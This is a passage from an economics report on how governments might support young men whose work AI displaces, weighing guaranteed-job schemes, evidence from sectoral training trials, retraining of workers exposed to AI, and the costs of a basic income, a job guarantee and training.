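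There is no evidence yet on whether participants find ordinary jobs afterwards, because few if any could have finished a six-month placement by early December. An evaluation comparable with the earlier British studies would need to follow them until at least 2028.

Even if the scheme works well, most young men not in education, employment or training (NEET) won't qualify. IFS, an economic research institute, estimated that about 100,000 young people had no paid work, had received Universal Credit for at least a year and were required to look for a job, roughly a tenth of all NEET young people in Britain. When an MP asked how many people were eligible in each area, the minister gave only the national target (UK Parliament, *Youth Guarantee*, 2026).

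When the waiting time falls to 12 months in April 2027, people who receive the health element of Universal Credit will also be able to volunteer for the scheme. *Care leavers to be fast-tracked into work through guaranteed jobs scheme* (2026) promises young people leaving care a job from the first day of their claim. The government has also accepted a recommendation from Alan Milburn's review that every young person who is neither earning nor learning should have a route into education, training, work experience or a job. The minister, Pat McFadden, added in the *Work and Pensions Secretary statement on the Milburn review* (2026) that those who can take part "should be expected to take up the support available".

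That expectation comes with penalties. Sylhet Mirror's *Young unemployed told to engage with jobs scheme or risk benefit cuts* reported that McFadden had already said young claimants who did not engage would face "sanctions". The IFS cited reports that people who refused a placement without a reasonable excuse could lose benefits.

The earlier evaluations are a less reliable guide to schemes with sanctions. People could refuse the jobs in Marienthal, and participation was voluntary in Kickstart and in the Future Jobs Fund during the period evaluated. A scheme with sanctions will include more people who don't want the job on offer, and they may gain less from it. It may also push some men to stop claiming benefits, which would remove them from the scheme's statistics without putting them in work. However, compulsion could reach discouraged men who would never volunteer but would be glad of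 the job once they started.

### Waiting for a guaranteed job

Critics worry that people will stop looking for ordinary work if they know that the state will eventually employ them. Kasy and Lehner set this out in a model in which an unemployed person keeps searching as long as the likely gain from finding an ordinary job is worth the effort. As the date of the guaranteed job approaches, he has less to lose by waiting, so he searches less. A higher wage in the guaranteed job or a shorter wait reduces his search further. If the guaranteed job is better than any he could find, he stops searching before it starts and has no reason to leave it.

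The model predicts that people in Gramatneusiedl should have found ordinary jobs more slowly than people elsewhere as they approached nine months of unemployment. Instead, they found work faster than people in the comparison towns at every stage before nine months, and their rate of finding work fell more slowly over time. Kasy and Lehner did not plan this test before the scheme began, and the town is small, but the result makes a large fall in job search unlikely.

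Guaranteed jobs can seriously discourage private work when they are better than private jobs, as in the oil-rich Gulf states. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reports that state-guaranteed jobs were widespread there before oil prices crashed in 2014, and that public jobs offered security, higher pay and lighter workloads. Many young citizens chose to stay unemployed while they waited for a public job rather than work for a private company.

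Few people are likely to spend a year on benefits to get a six-month job at the minimum wage. But a young man whose parents support him can wait longer than most, and a permanent guarantee with good pay would give him more reason to. The Swedish lottery results suggest that men are more likely to marry when their long-term finances look secure, and a short, badly paid placement doesn't provide that security. But a job good enough to support a family would also be more attractive to wait for.

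### Effects on other workers

A subsidised worker may take a job that someone else would have had. Kasy and Lehner calculate that if every job in the scheme had displaced an ordinary one, short-term unemployment in Gramatneusiedl would have risen from 3% to 4.5%. They compared the town with a weighted average of similar towns and found no such rise. They can't rule out a smaller amount of displacement, because unemployment in a small town varies a lot from month to month.

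British officials assume more displacement. The guidance used in the Future Jobs Fund evaluation suggests deducting about 45% of the time spent in subsidised jobs, and about 20% of the additional time in ordinary jobs, to account for work that other people lost. The 20% deduction reduces the fund's lasting effect from about 11 extra people in work per 100 participants to between 8 and 9. The evaluators call both deductions very uncertain and used them only to test how much their cost-benefit results would change.

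A subsidised worker is probably more likely to displace someone in a shop than in a community project. A chain of chemists already employs people to stack shelves, while a town may have nobody on its payroll to restore old furniture. If a fully funded worker takes one of the shelf-stacking jobs, the person who misses out may be another young man who has been unemployed for only three months. Moving jobs towards people who have waited longest could still have some benefit, because employers become more reluctant to hire someone the longer he has been out of work. But if AI makes entry-level jobs scarcer, a scheme that mainly shares out existing vacancies will help less than one that creates new work.

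A large enough guarantee could also change what private employers pay. India's rural employment guarantee entitled households to up to 100 days of paid manual work a year, but officials often failed to provide the work or paid late. Muralidharan and colleagues studied a reform that improved the scheme and reached areas in random order. Kasy and Lehner report that the reform brought large benefits outside the scheme and did not reduce private employment. Private wages rose, and poor households gained more from private work than from the scheme.

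A job guarantee can lead employers to raise wages without hiring fewer people. Suppose a landowner pays ten labourers 150 rupees a day and would have to offer 170 to attract an eleventh. He would have to pay all eleven the higher wage, so the extra worker would cost him 370 rupees a day (11 × 170 − 10 × 150), and he decides not to hire. If the guarantee pays 200 rupees, he must offer everyone at least that much. But the eleventh worker now adds only 200 rupees to his daily wage bill, so he may hire more people than before, provided that each produces more than 200 rupees' worth of crops.

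The same thing could happen in parts of rich countries where a few employers dominate the market for unskilled work. Britain's scheme is unlikely to have this effect, since it pays no more than the minimum wage and is open only to people who have been claiming benefits for a long time. A young warehouse worker can't threaten to leave for a guaranteed job if he would have to spend a year unemployed first.

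### Finding useful work

Job programmes have found worthwhile work for participants, despite the common objection that governments will run out of it. In Gramatneusiedl, participants looked after children, renovated buildings, maintained public gardens and helped elderly residents with daily tasks. Some proposed their own projects, including a bicycle trail and the refurbishment of the local museum. The CCC found work for far more men, because parks, forests and damaged farmland needed a lot of unskilled labour.

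The Future Jobs Fund evaluators had no data on the value of what participants produced, so they tried two extreme assumptions, that it was worth as much as it cost to employ them and that it was worth nothing. They thought both were unrealistic.

Good jobs also require a lot of organisation. The Austrian scheme began with 62 participants, adapted jobs to their health, skills and interests, and provided instructors and social workers to support them. Finding suitable work for tens of thousands of young people is harder, which may be why Britain relies on large retailers. Those employers can take people quickly but are less likely to create new work for them. A young man who has been isolated for years may also need more support than a busy shop manager can give him.

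### When AI can do the guaranteed work

A job guarantee makes most sense as a response to AI if people do work that machines can't. Some current placements, in administration and warehouses, don't fit that description. Six months in such a job could still teach a young man to turn up on time and give him a reference, but the occupation might offer him fewer openings by the time he finished.

Conservation and care look like better choices. Work on paths, rivers and woodland is hard to automate because every site is different, and elderly people may want a carer partly for company. But some young men would be unsuited to care work, and vulnerable people should not have to rely on a helper who is there only to avoid a sanction.

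Supporters of a guarantee can also reply that if its main purpose is to give a man company, a routine and a recognised place in the community, rather than to restore furniture, it doesn't matter much whether a machine could do the work. The Marienthal results partly support this, because participants felt more active and more recognised even though many had little prospect of an ordinary job. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, benefits like these can also justify subsidising work whose output is worth less than the wage.

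However, the participants in Marienthal did work that their neighbours could see and use. Nobody has tested whether people would feel the same if everyone knew that a robot could do the job better for a tenth of the cost. Public employees in Arab countries are more satisfied with their lives than private employees despite having lighter workloads, which suggests that people can be happy in undemanding jobs. But public jobs there also offer better pay and more security, and have traditionally carried high status. A temporary job for people who couldn't find other work may carry a stigma instead.

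Company and status are also not enough for a young man if AI has removed only the junior posts in his occupation. Weeding a public garden or stacking shelves will not prepare a graduate to be an accountant. A subsidised job alongside an experienced accountant would serve him better, but the employer would have to spend time supervising him and the government would have to pay a wage.

If AI eventually does nearly all paid work, a guaranteed job would be a basic income that people receive only if they turn up. Without that condition, some men would use their freedom better, such as those who want to study or raise children, but others would be lonelier. Governments could accommodate both groups by paying everyone a basic income and offering voluntary jobs on top. They would then learn how many young men wanted the jobs for more than the money.

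## Randomised trials of training for young men and displaced workers

A training course might qualify a young man for skilled work, which six months in a shop won't do. Randomised trials, mostly American, show that large public training programmes have usually raised earnings a little or not at all. A few smaller programmes have raised earnings a lot, but they select their trainees carefully, and men with the weakest ties to work seldom get in.

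### What the trials found

The Job Training Partnership Act governed federal training for poor and laid-off Americans in the 1980s and 1990s. In the act's national trial, adults' earnings rose modestly, but young men who had left school gained nothing. The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced it, also had a national trial. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reports that both acts' adult programmes produced smaller gains than the best sectoral training, which prepares people for jobs in one industry.

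The table compares three public programmes for young people with four trials of sectoral training.

| Programme | Who took part | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Job Corps, YouthBuild and New York's Young Adult Internship Program | Disadvantaged young people | Under 10% after three to four years |
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | 2,564 low-income adults | Up 14% in year 2 and 12% in about year 6 |
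| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three providers) | 1,014 low-income adults | Up 29% in year 2 |
| Project Quest | Mostly Hispanic women training for health care | No clear gain until year 4, up 15% in year 11 |
| Year Up | Over 2,500 people aged 18 to 24 | Up nearly 40% in year 2 and 34% in year 5 |

Year Up has the largest effect and the most relevant participants. It takes young adults who have finished high school but are not established in work or college. They spend six months learning technical and workplace skills, then six months as interns, often at large companies. Men made up 59% of the trial's participants, and Blueprints, a register of evaluated programmes, reports that the men benefited as much as the women. So training can substantially raise some young men's earnings.

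WorkAdvance is a useful check on this because its four providers followed the same model in different industries, and three of them trained mostly men. The last column of the table gives average annual earnings in 2013–2015 for all workers in an occupation that trainees often entered.

| Provider | Share of men | Trained people for | Effect on earnings, years 2–3 | Pay in a common job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
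| Per Scholas, New York | 87% | Information technology | +31% | Computer support, $49,000 |
| Madison Strategies, Tulsa | 84% | Transport and manufacturing | +6% | Lorry driver, $30,000 |
| St. Nicks Alliance, New York | 85% | Pest control and environmental clean-up | −1% | Pest control, $27,000 |
| Towards Employment, Ohio | 41% | Health care and manufacturing | +12% | Personal care aide, $13,000 |

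Only the Per Scholas effect is statistically significant. *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* (Kanengiser and Schaberg, 2022) found that earnings at Per Scholas were still 14% higher in the seventh year, while the other three providers had no significant effect on average earnings. However, St. Nicks Alliance and Towards Employment raised the share of people earning at least $40,000.

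One likely reason for Per Scholas's success is that computing jobs pay more than pest control. Per Scholas also had more experience of this kind of training, and 30% of its recruits already had a college-level qualification, against 10% to 17% elsewhere. We therefore can't infer from its success how much a less educated man would gain from the same course.

### Why the best programmes work

Sectoral programmes pay for training in general skills that employers are reluctant to teach, and trainees leave with a certificate that many firms recognise. Programme staff keep in touch with firms, so they know which skills are in demand and can vouch for trainees whom recruiters might otherwise ignore. They also help trainees through crises at home or work that might make them drop out.

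These programmes mainly move people into better jobs. WorkAdvance raised the share of people working in the target industry from 21% to 45% after about two years. In the second and third years, it raised earnings by 13% but the number of quarters with any earnings by only 5%. If the whole gain had come from extra quarters of work, people would have had to earn more than two and a half times the usual amount in each extra quarter. Most of the gain must therefore have come from higher pay for people who would have been working anyway.

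There is some evidence that the courses matter more than the job placement and support that accompany them. Madison Strategies and Towards Employment began by trying to place about half of their recruits in jobs before training them. They later trained almost everyone first, and people who joined after this change seem to have gained more. But the difference could be due to chance or to the providers' growing experience.

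### Who gets in

MDRC, which evaluated WorkAdvance, found that on average only one in five applicants was eligible and qualified. Depending on the provider, applicants had to read and do arithmetic at a sixth-grade to tenth-grade level, pass a drug test or have finished high school. They also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which tested their motivation.

The providers screened applicants before the lottery that decided who got a place, so the screening doesn't bias the trials, but it does limit whom the results describe. At every WorkAdvance provider, at least 96% of participants had worked before, although many were unemployed.

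A 23-year-old who left school early and spends his days at home would probably not get a place on such a course. He may never hear about it, not apply, lack the required diploma or miss the interview. Even if he got a place, the programme might not solve his main problem, being out of work, since none of the WorkAdvance providers had a significant effect on employment in the seventh year.

Relaxing the entry rules might not work either. Katz and colleagues think screening makes well-paying employers more willing to consider people they would normally reject. If a programme sent employers trainees who often failed to turn up, the employers might stop hiring even its capable graduates.

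Programmes that seek out detached young people start at a more basic level. YouthBuild combines building work with classes towards a high-school qualification. The National Guard's Youth ChalleNGe takes high-school dropouts aged 16 to 18, mostly boys, into about five months of quasi-military residential training, followed by a year of mentoring. In a randomised trial, participants were earning about a fifth more than the control group three years after joining. That is a good result for teenagers with poor prospects, but they had volunteered to live under military discipline, which many detached men wouldn't do.

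Dan Bloom and Cynthia Miller of MDRC propose linking the two kinds of programme. A young man would start in YouthBuild or a subsidised job and move on to sectoral training once he could pass the entry tests. This seems more promising than sending him straight to a demanding course. It would also give subsidised jobs a clearer purpose, since turning up for six months is good evidence that someone will finish a course. But people could drop out at each extra stage, and the separate trials can't show how many would complete the whole route.

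### Career Academies

The trial of Career Academies is the most informative for this subject because it followed both the earnings and the family lives of young men. A Career Academy is a small school of 150 to 200 students within an American high school. Students take academic classes alongside courses on a theme such as health or finance, and local employers offer work experience, talks and job-shadowing.

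*Career Academies* (Kemple and Willner, 2008) describes a trial in nine high schools, most of them in or near big cities. More students applied than the Academies could take, so a lottery decided who was offered a place. The trial began with 1,764 students, and 81% answered a survey eight years after they were due to graduate, when most were about 26. More than 80% were Hispanic or African-American.

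Young men who won a place earned $3,731 (17%) a year more than those who didn't, or nearly $30,000 more over the eight years. They worked in 80 of the 96 months and averaged about 36 hours a week, compared with 74 months and 32 hours for the others. Their hourly pay was also higher in the first four years. Young women's earnings showed no clear change.

Among men who answered both the four-year and eight-year surveys, the gain is smaller but still significant, at about $24,000 over the eight years. But the 17% may understate what the programme can do, because the researchers counted all the students who won a place as part of the Academy group, although about 15% of them never enrolled and another 30% left early.

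The effects on family life were large too.

| Young men, eight years after high school | Offered a place | Not offered a place |
|---|---|---|
| Married and living with their wife | 36% | 27% |
| Fathers with custody of a child | 37% | 25% |
| Fathers without custody | 12% | 18% |
| Living with a partner and children | 30% | 23% |
| Living with parents or guardians | 31% | 29% |

The Academies seem to have changed how men lived as fathers more than whether they became fathers. About 48% of the men offered a place had children, compared with 43% of those not offered one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But among fathers, about 76% of those offered a place had custody, compared with 58% of the others.

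The nine-point difference in marriage comes from a survey with fewer than 600 men, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 point to 17. The researchers also tested many outcomes, which makes a few chance findings likely. Still, the results are consistent with men's earnings affecting marriage, since young women's earnings didn't clearly rise and their marriage rate hardly changed (39% against 38%).

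The OpenResearch payments did not clearly affect marriage, although they were worth more per year than the Academies' earnings gain. This may be because the Academy men had steadier work that they could expect to keep, which would fit the Swedish lottery results. But the Academies also gave students closer support from teachers and classmates, which might have helped them form stable relationships regardless of pay.

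The extra earnings did not come from more education. Both groups were about equally likely to finish high school and to gain a later qualification, and the Academies didn't raise test scores. Earnings gains tended to be larger where students had much more contact with employers, through work experience, job-shadowing and careers advice. Kemple and Willner call this evidence only suggestive, because other parts of the programme could explain the larger gains.

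A Career Academy can't help a man of 23 who is already out of work. It might prevent some boys from reaching that point, but the trial is weak evidence of this, because nearly 90% of both groups were working when it ended. The students also left school around the turn of the century, long before chatbots. The researchers chose Academies that had run the full programme for at least two years, so a school that only adds a few careers talks probably wouldn't get the same results.

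The cost is low for an effect of this size. Social Programs That Work (2017), a website that reviews randomised trials, cites an estimate that four Academies in California cost $3,800 to $7,600 per student in total. A young man with the trial's average gain would earn that much extra within about two years of leaving school.

### Retraining workers exposed to AI

The best results in the sectoral trials came from training for computing, business and finance, where AI now threatens entry-level jobs. For example, people who trained to staff computer help desks in 2012 were entering a growing field, but chatbots can now answer many of the questions those staff handled.

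*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on retraining people whose jobs AI could do. It uses records from the main federal training system between 2012 and 2023 to compare workers in about 108,000 periods of training with similar workers who received only help in finding a job. The trainees most exposed to AI had often been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks. The least exposed included movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers, according to an interview about the study (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

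After training, workers from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than the comparison group, a gain of roughly 14%. This gain was about 25% smaller than the gain for workers from less exposed jobs. Exposed workers who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for all exposed workers.

This suggests that people gained less when they trained for jobs that AI could also do. It does not show whether learning to use AI pays, because the study classes an occupation as AI-intensive if machines could do many of its tasks. A course in routine office work may therefore count, while a course that teaches electricians to use AI may not.

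In a later version of the study, with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because these workers moved into less exposed occupations. This is encouraging, since it suggests that displaced workers can move out of jobs exposed to AI. But the later gain equals $12,000 a year, more than twice the gain at Per Scholas, and some of it may not be due to the training, which was not assigned at random. Caseworkers helped decide who got a course, and they may have favoured people who were already more likely to do well.

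The results also provide little evidence about young men trying to get a first job. The 2012–2023 analysis includes only people who had earnings both before and after training, and follows them for only three quarters afterwards. Fewer than 1% of trainees in the federal records were in the programme for people aged 14 to 24.

Gains were largest when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that firms then consider lower-ranked applicants, for whom a certificate makes more difference. An earlier review of more than 200 evaluations concluded instead that such programmes help more when jobs are scarce. The disagreement matters because hiring has slowed since 2024, and AI could keep entry-level hiring weak even when the rest of the economy recovers.

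When jobs are scarce, people who receive training may also take jobs from others. In a large French experiment cited by Katz and colleagues, some of the jobs found by young people who received job-search help would otherwise have gone to others, mainly where unemployment was high. Training that fills a real shortage should take fewer jobs from others than job-search help does. But if AI cuts the number of junior posts in an occupation, training more people for it will mostly change who gets the remaining posts.

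### Will the job last long enough?

A displaced man who retrains and finds work can still end up worse off if AI takes over his new occupation before the training has paid for itself. How long he must work to break even depends on the length and cost of the course and the increase in pay.

Suppose a six-month course costs $10,000, half in teaching and half in lost wages, and raises a man's earnings by $4,000 a year. Suppose a two-year course costs $50,000, including $30,000 in lost wages, and raises his earnings by $12,000 a year. If the job outlasts the course, the net gain is g × (L − d) − C, where g is the yearly gain in earnings, L the number of years from enrolment until the job disappears, d the length of the course in years and C its cost. The table ignores interest and taxes, and assumes he starts work as soon as he finishes the course.

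| The job disappears after | Six-month course | Two-year course |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −$4,000 | −$50,000 |
| 5 years | +$8,000 | −$14,000 |
| 10 years | +$28,000 | +$46,000 |

The short course pays for itself three years after he enrols, and the long one after a little over six. If the job is certain to last ten years, the long course is better. If the job is equally likely to last five years or ten, the short course is slightly better, with an average net gain of $18,000 against $16,000 and no risk of a loss. Uncertainty about how soon AI will displace workers therefore favours short courses, even when longer ones lead to better jobs.

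The programmes vary in how long they take to recover their costs. Per Scholas had a net cost of about $4,500 per person and raised earnings by about $28,700 over five years, so the training would have been worthwhile even if the jobs had disappeared soon afterwards. Year Up cost about $23,100 and produced benefits of about $38,500 in five years. Project Quest probably took about nine years to recover its costs, and it is now risky to assume that any office job will last that long.

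This example is too pessimistic if skills carry over to other work. Only 39% of the former Academy students said their job was related to what they studied at school, yet the young men still earned more. A trainee who learns to deal with customers, solve problems and work to a timetable keeps those abilities when his occupation shrinks.

For beginners, however, the example may be too optimistic. A man who is still in class when firms stop recruiting juniors gets nothing from the course, even if the occupation survives for another 20 years. Programmes can reduce this risk by securing internships or job offers before the course begins, and by changing what they teach. Per Scholas moved from computer repair to a broader range of technical skills between its two trials. It produced large gains both times, but it had several years to adapt. If AI eventually does every task, as in some economic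 models, no course will raise earnings for long.

### Training men for health, education and care

The trials suggest that the gain from training for health care depends heavily on which job a person trains for. The sector still looks like a natural choice for displaced men, since it has recently provided most of America's job growth and much of the work is hard to automate. A longer course is also less risky when the job it leads to is likely to last.

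Project Quest supported people through one to three years of college, often towards nursing or another well-paid job. Its trainees earned slightly less at first and substantially more later. But three recent health programmes that offered six to eight months of training did not detectably raise earnings within three years. Katz and colleagues note that people in these programmes received little more training than the comparison groups, who found training elsewhere, and that the programmes seem to have aimed at worse-paid jobs.

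Pay is one reason men might refuse. In the earnings data for WorkAdvance's target jobs, personal care aides averaged about $13,000 a year and light-lorry drivers about $30,000. Part of the difference comes from aides' shorter hours, but a driver who loses his job to a driverless van would still have good reason to look elsewhere before becoming an aide. Nursing and teaching pay better, but they require years of study, and men who struggled at school may not want to go back.

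There is little evidence on whether men would enter health training, and it is mostly discouraging. In the sectoral trials, health programmes mainly attracted women, while programmes in computing, transport and manufacturing mainly attracted men. Participants chose their own courses, though, and displaced men with fewer alternatives might choose differently. The import study gives some reason to doubt this, because most of the young men who lost work did not go back to study.

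Paying men a wage while they train would remove one obstacle, since lost wages made up $30,000 of the $50,000 cost in the two-year example. A hospital could also let recruits try the work for a few weeks before they committed to a long course. Some would find they liked it, and those who didn't could leave before giving up two years.

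## Cost estimates for the three responses

Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about 20 times as much as offering jobs to young people who are neither working nor studying, and the jobs would cost several times as much as training. These totals don't show which response is the best value, because the three reach very different numbers of people and the government gets some of the money back.

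### Gross and net cost

The gross cost of a programme is what the government pays out. The net cost is that amount minus the taxes the programme brings in and the benefits it replaces. The difference is largest for a universal basic income, because most recipients also pay the tax that funds it.

Suppose four people each receive $12,000 a year, funded by a new 25% tax on earnings.

| Earnings | Payment | New tax | Net gain |
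|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $24,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | +$6,000 |
| $48,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $120,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | −$18,000 |

The gross cost of the basic income is $48,000, but only $18,000 moves from one person to another. Supporters of a basic income prefer the smaller figure, which better measures how much some people lose to others. The gross cost still matters because the government has to collect all $48,000 through a tax that discourages work.

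*The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom* (Widerquist and Arndt, 2023) estimates the net cost of a roughly poverty-level basic income at £45 billion a year, or 2% of GDP. The estimate comes from a microsimulation, which applies a proposed set of payments and taxes to data on real households.

### Four American budgets

The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) reports federal receipts of $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *12-Month Deficit Totals $1.7 Trillion, Debt Approaches 100% of GDP* puts the deficit at $1.78 trillion, or 5.9% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $30.2 trillion. The four budgets below include women because the programmes would be open to both sexes.

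Paying every adult $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, or 62% of federal receipts. The Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) counts 341.8 million Americans, of whom 72.0 million are under 18, leaving 269.8 million adults. The $481 million that Corinth and Mayhew counted across 122 American pilots would fund these payments for less than an hour and a half.

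This rough estimate of net cost assumes that workers as a group pay back in tax what they receive. About 163.5 million people had jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, so about 106 million adults did not. Paying them would cost $1.28 trillion, or 4.2% of GDP. Many of them are retired. If the payment replaced the first $12,000 of Social Security for all 64.6 million people aged 65 and over, it would save up to $775 billion, lowering the net cost to about $500 billion. Both net figures leave out the money that would move from high-paid to low-paid workers.

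Giving $12,000 to every adult aged 18 to 29 would have a gross cost of $659 billion, assuming that a quarter of the 91.9 million people aged 25 to 44 are under 30. That assumption gives 23.0 million people aged 25 to 29. Adding the 31.9 million aged 18 to 24 brings the total to 54.9 million.

Restricting the payment to young people cuts the gross cost by four-fifths, but the net cost by much less. If taxable incomes are worth 60% of GDP, funding the payment would take a new tax of about 3.6% on them. A 25-year-old earning $40,000 would pay about $1,450 in this tax and keep more than $10,500 of his payment. Nearly all the money would therefore be a transfer from older people to younger ones, and the net cost would be around $600 billion. Withdrawing the payment as young people earn more would make it far cheaper but turn it into a negative income tax.

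**A guaranteed job.** The St. Louis Fed found that 16% of people aged 18 to 24 were neither working nor studying in 2024, and the share had hardly changed by December 2025. The National Center for Education Statistics put the figure at 13% for 2022. Applying 16% to everyone aged 18 to 29 gives 8.8 million people.

Half of them might take a job. Almost everyone offered a job in Marienthal took it, but they were registered as unemployed, and most young American men who are NEET aren't looking for work. The cost per job comes from *Public Service Employment* (Wray, Dantas and colleagues, 2018), a Levy Economics Institute proposal to guarantee work at $15 an hour for an average of 32 hours a week. Wages come to $15 × 32 × 52 = $24,960 a year. Adding 20% for benefits and 25% for materials and other costs brings the total to $36,192. For 4.4 million people, that is $159 billion a year.

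Take-up of one-third would lower the bill to $106 billion, and full take-up would double it to $318 billion. Prices have risen roughly 30% since 2018, so matching the original wage in real terms would take nearly $20 an hour and bring the total to about $212 billion.

Wray and colleagues assume that the federal government saves the equivalent of 5% of wages on Medicaid and another 5% on tax credits for low earners. With the worker's 7.65% payroll tax, the government recovers about $4,400 per job, so the net cost is about $140 billion. The actual saving may be smaller, because childless young people get little from those credits.

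**Sectoral training.** About one in five WorkAdvance applicants qualified for a place. If the same share of the 8.8 million enrolled, training those 1.8 million people would cost $8 billion at Per Scholas's net cost of $4,500 each, or $41 billion at Year Up's $23,100. Unlike the other three budgets, this one covers a one-time cost per person.

| | People | Gross cost | Share of GDP | Rough net cost |
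|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month, every adult | 269.8 million | $3.24 trillion a year | 10.7% | $0.5–1.3 trillion |
| $1,000 a month, ages 18–29 | 54.9 million | $659 billion a year | 2.2% | About $600 billion |
| Guaranteed job, half of NEETs aged 18–29 | 4.4 million | $159 billion a year | 0.5% | About $140 billion |
| Sectoral training, a fifth of the same group | 1.8 million | $8–41 billion, once | 0.03–0.13% | Lower, if earnings rise |

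### The Levy plan and its critics

The full Levy plan is open to adults of any age, so it is much bigger. Wray and colleagues expected 11.6 to 15.4 million participants at its peak and a direct cost of $409 to $543 billion a year. They put the net cost at 0.83% to 1.62% of GDP, partly because participants' spending would create 3.3 to 4.2 million private jobs at the peak, and those workers would pay taxes too. In their simulation, the plan raises inflation by at most 0.74 percentage points.

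The main results assume that the Federal Reserve doesn't raise interest rates in response. Wray and colleagues also say the government could fund the plan without raising taxes. That is harder to accept now, with a deficit of $2.0 trillion in the first 11 months of fiscal 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

Critics think many more people would sign up. The Niskanen Center's *The Economics of a Job Guarantee* cites a 2015 estimate that more than 65 million workers earned under $15 an hour, and warns that workers would move into guaranteed jobs in large numbers if private employers can't match the offer. If a tenth of the 65 million switched, the annual cost would rise by about $235 billion. Wages have risen since, so the same offer would attract fewer people today. Restricting the guarantee to young NEETs would also reduce the number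 who sign up, although some badly paid workers might quit to qualify.

Another objection is that a job guarantee would be hard to manage. Dollars & Sense's *A Green Job Guarantee* reports economist Dean Baker's point that the federal government employs only 2.2 million people outside the postal service. Even the smaller guarantee costed here would employ twice as many. For this reason, the Levy plan would leave hiring to local governments and charities.

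INET Oxford (2023) forecast that the job guarantee in Marienthal would cost €29,841 per participant a year. A year of Austrian unemployment benefits costs about €30,000, so the guarantee's net cost looked close to zero. Most young Americans outside work and education receive far less than that in benefits, so an American guarantee would save much less.

### Value for each public dollar

The marginal value of public funds (MVPF) is a programme's benefit to recipients divided by its net cost to the government. If the government gives someone $100 and nothing else changes, the MVPF is 1. If the recipient then works less and pays $10 less in tax, the net cost rises to $110 and the MVPF falls to 0.91.

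Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the OpenResearch payments reduced tax revenue by about 4 cents per dollar paid, which gives a marginal value of public funds (MVPF) of 1/1.04, or 0.96. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity reports that public revenue fell by about €90 for each €1,200 payment in the German trial, which gives an MVPF of 0.93.

American recipients' households gave up 28 cents of other income for every dollar they received, but this lowers these values only slightly, because only the lost tax counts as a cost and low earners pay little tax. Recipients chose to work less, so economists assume the free time was worth about as much to them as the pay they gave up. That assumption is doubtful for a 21-year-old who doesn't realise how much early work experience will matter later. The lost tax could also be larger under a universal payment, because better-paid workers pay higher tax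 rates.

Economics for Inclusive Prosperity puts the net public cost of the Marienthal guarantee at about €220 per participant a month and the gain in participants' income at €153. Counting income alone, the marginal value of public funds is 0.70. It would reach 1 if companionship, routine and useful work were worth another €67 a month to participants and their neighbours, which seems likely given how much participants' wellbeing improved. An earlier version of the evaluation by Kasy and Lehner was more favourable. They found that the employment service's spending rose by €388 per person a month, from €1,397 to €1,785, and that participants' incomes rose by the same amount.

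The British government's evaluation of the Future Jobs Fund estimated a net public cost of about £3,100 per participant and a gain to participants of about £4,000, which gives a marginal value of public funds (MVPF) of 1.3. Counting the estimated £6,850 benefit to employers would raise the MVPF to 3.5, but that benefit is very uncertain.

A training course can score much higher because trainees pay tax on their extra earnings. If a course costs C, raises total earnings by G, and the government takes a share t of the increase, then

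MVPF = (1 − t)G / (C − tG).

The MVPF is above 1 whenever G is greater than C, and economists call it infinite if the extra tax covers the whole cost. The training figures below assume t is 20%, count five years of gains, and treat Year Up's estimated benefits as earnings.

| Programme | Gain to participant | Net public cost | MVPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch payments | $1.00 | $1.04 | 0.96 |
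| German basic income trial | €1,200 | €1,290 | 0.93 |
| Marienthal, income only | €153 | €220 | 0.70 |
| Future Jobs Fund, participants only | £4,000 | £3,100 | 1.3 |
| Year Up | $30,800 | $15,400 | 2.0 |
| Per Scholas | $23,000 | Below zero | Infinite |

The last two rows describe unusually successful programmes with carefully chosen trainees. A $10,000 course that raised earnings by $500 a year for five years would have an MVPF of about 0.2, and many public training programmes are closer to that figure. The formula also counts all extra earnings as a benefit, even if the trainee worked longer hours to get them.

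The MVPF also gives a dollar the same weight whoever receives it. A government might reasonably prefer a job programme with an MVPF of 0.8 that reaches isolated young men to a course with an MVPF of 2.0 that would reject them.

### If wages and the taxes on them shrink

The federal government depends heavily on taxes on wages. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for February 2026* (2026) shows that taxes withheld at source, mostly from pay, supplied $1,535 billion of the $2,098 billion collected from October to February, or 73%. Corporate income tax supplied 5%. The wage share is probably nearer 70% over a full year, because people pay much of the tax on investment income in April. If total wages fell by 30%, the government would lose at least $1.1 trillion a year (30% of 70% of $5.2 trillion in annual revenue), while more people would need help.

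Higher profits would replace only some of this revenue. Suppose a firm replaces a worker on $60,000, whose job brought in $14,000 in federal taxes, with software that costs $10,000. If the firm keeps the $50,000 it saves as profit, the 21% corporate tax raises $10,500. If competition forces it to pass the savings on through lower prices, the tax raises nothing from them. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24%, in the first nine months of the fiscal year, so an AI boom doesn't guarantee more revenue from companies.

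Governments could tax capital more heavily, through taxes on profits, dividends, capital gains or wealth. This is attractive mainly because income from capital should grow as labour's share shrinks, and because officials wouldn't have to decide what counts as AI. But companies can move profits abroad, and higher taxes can discourage investment. In Korinek and Suh's model, investment pushes wages back up after automation, so a badly designed tax could delay that recovery. Letting firms deduct investment immediately would reduce this problem, because the tax would then fall mainly on unusually high profits.

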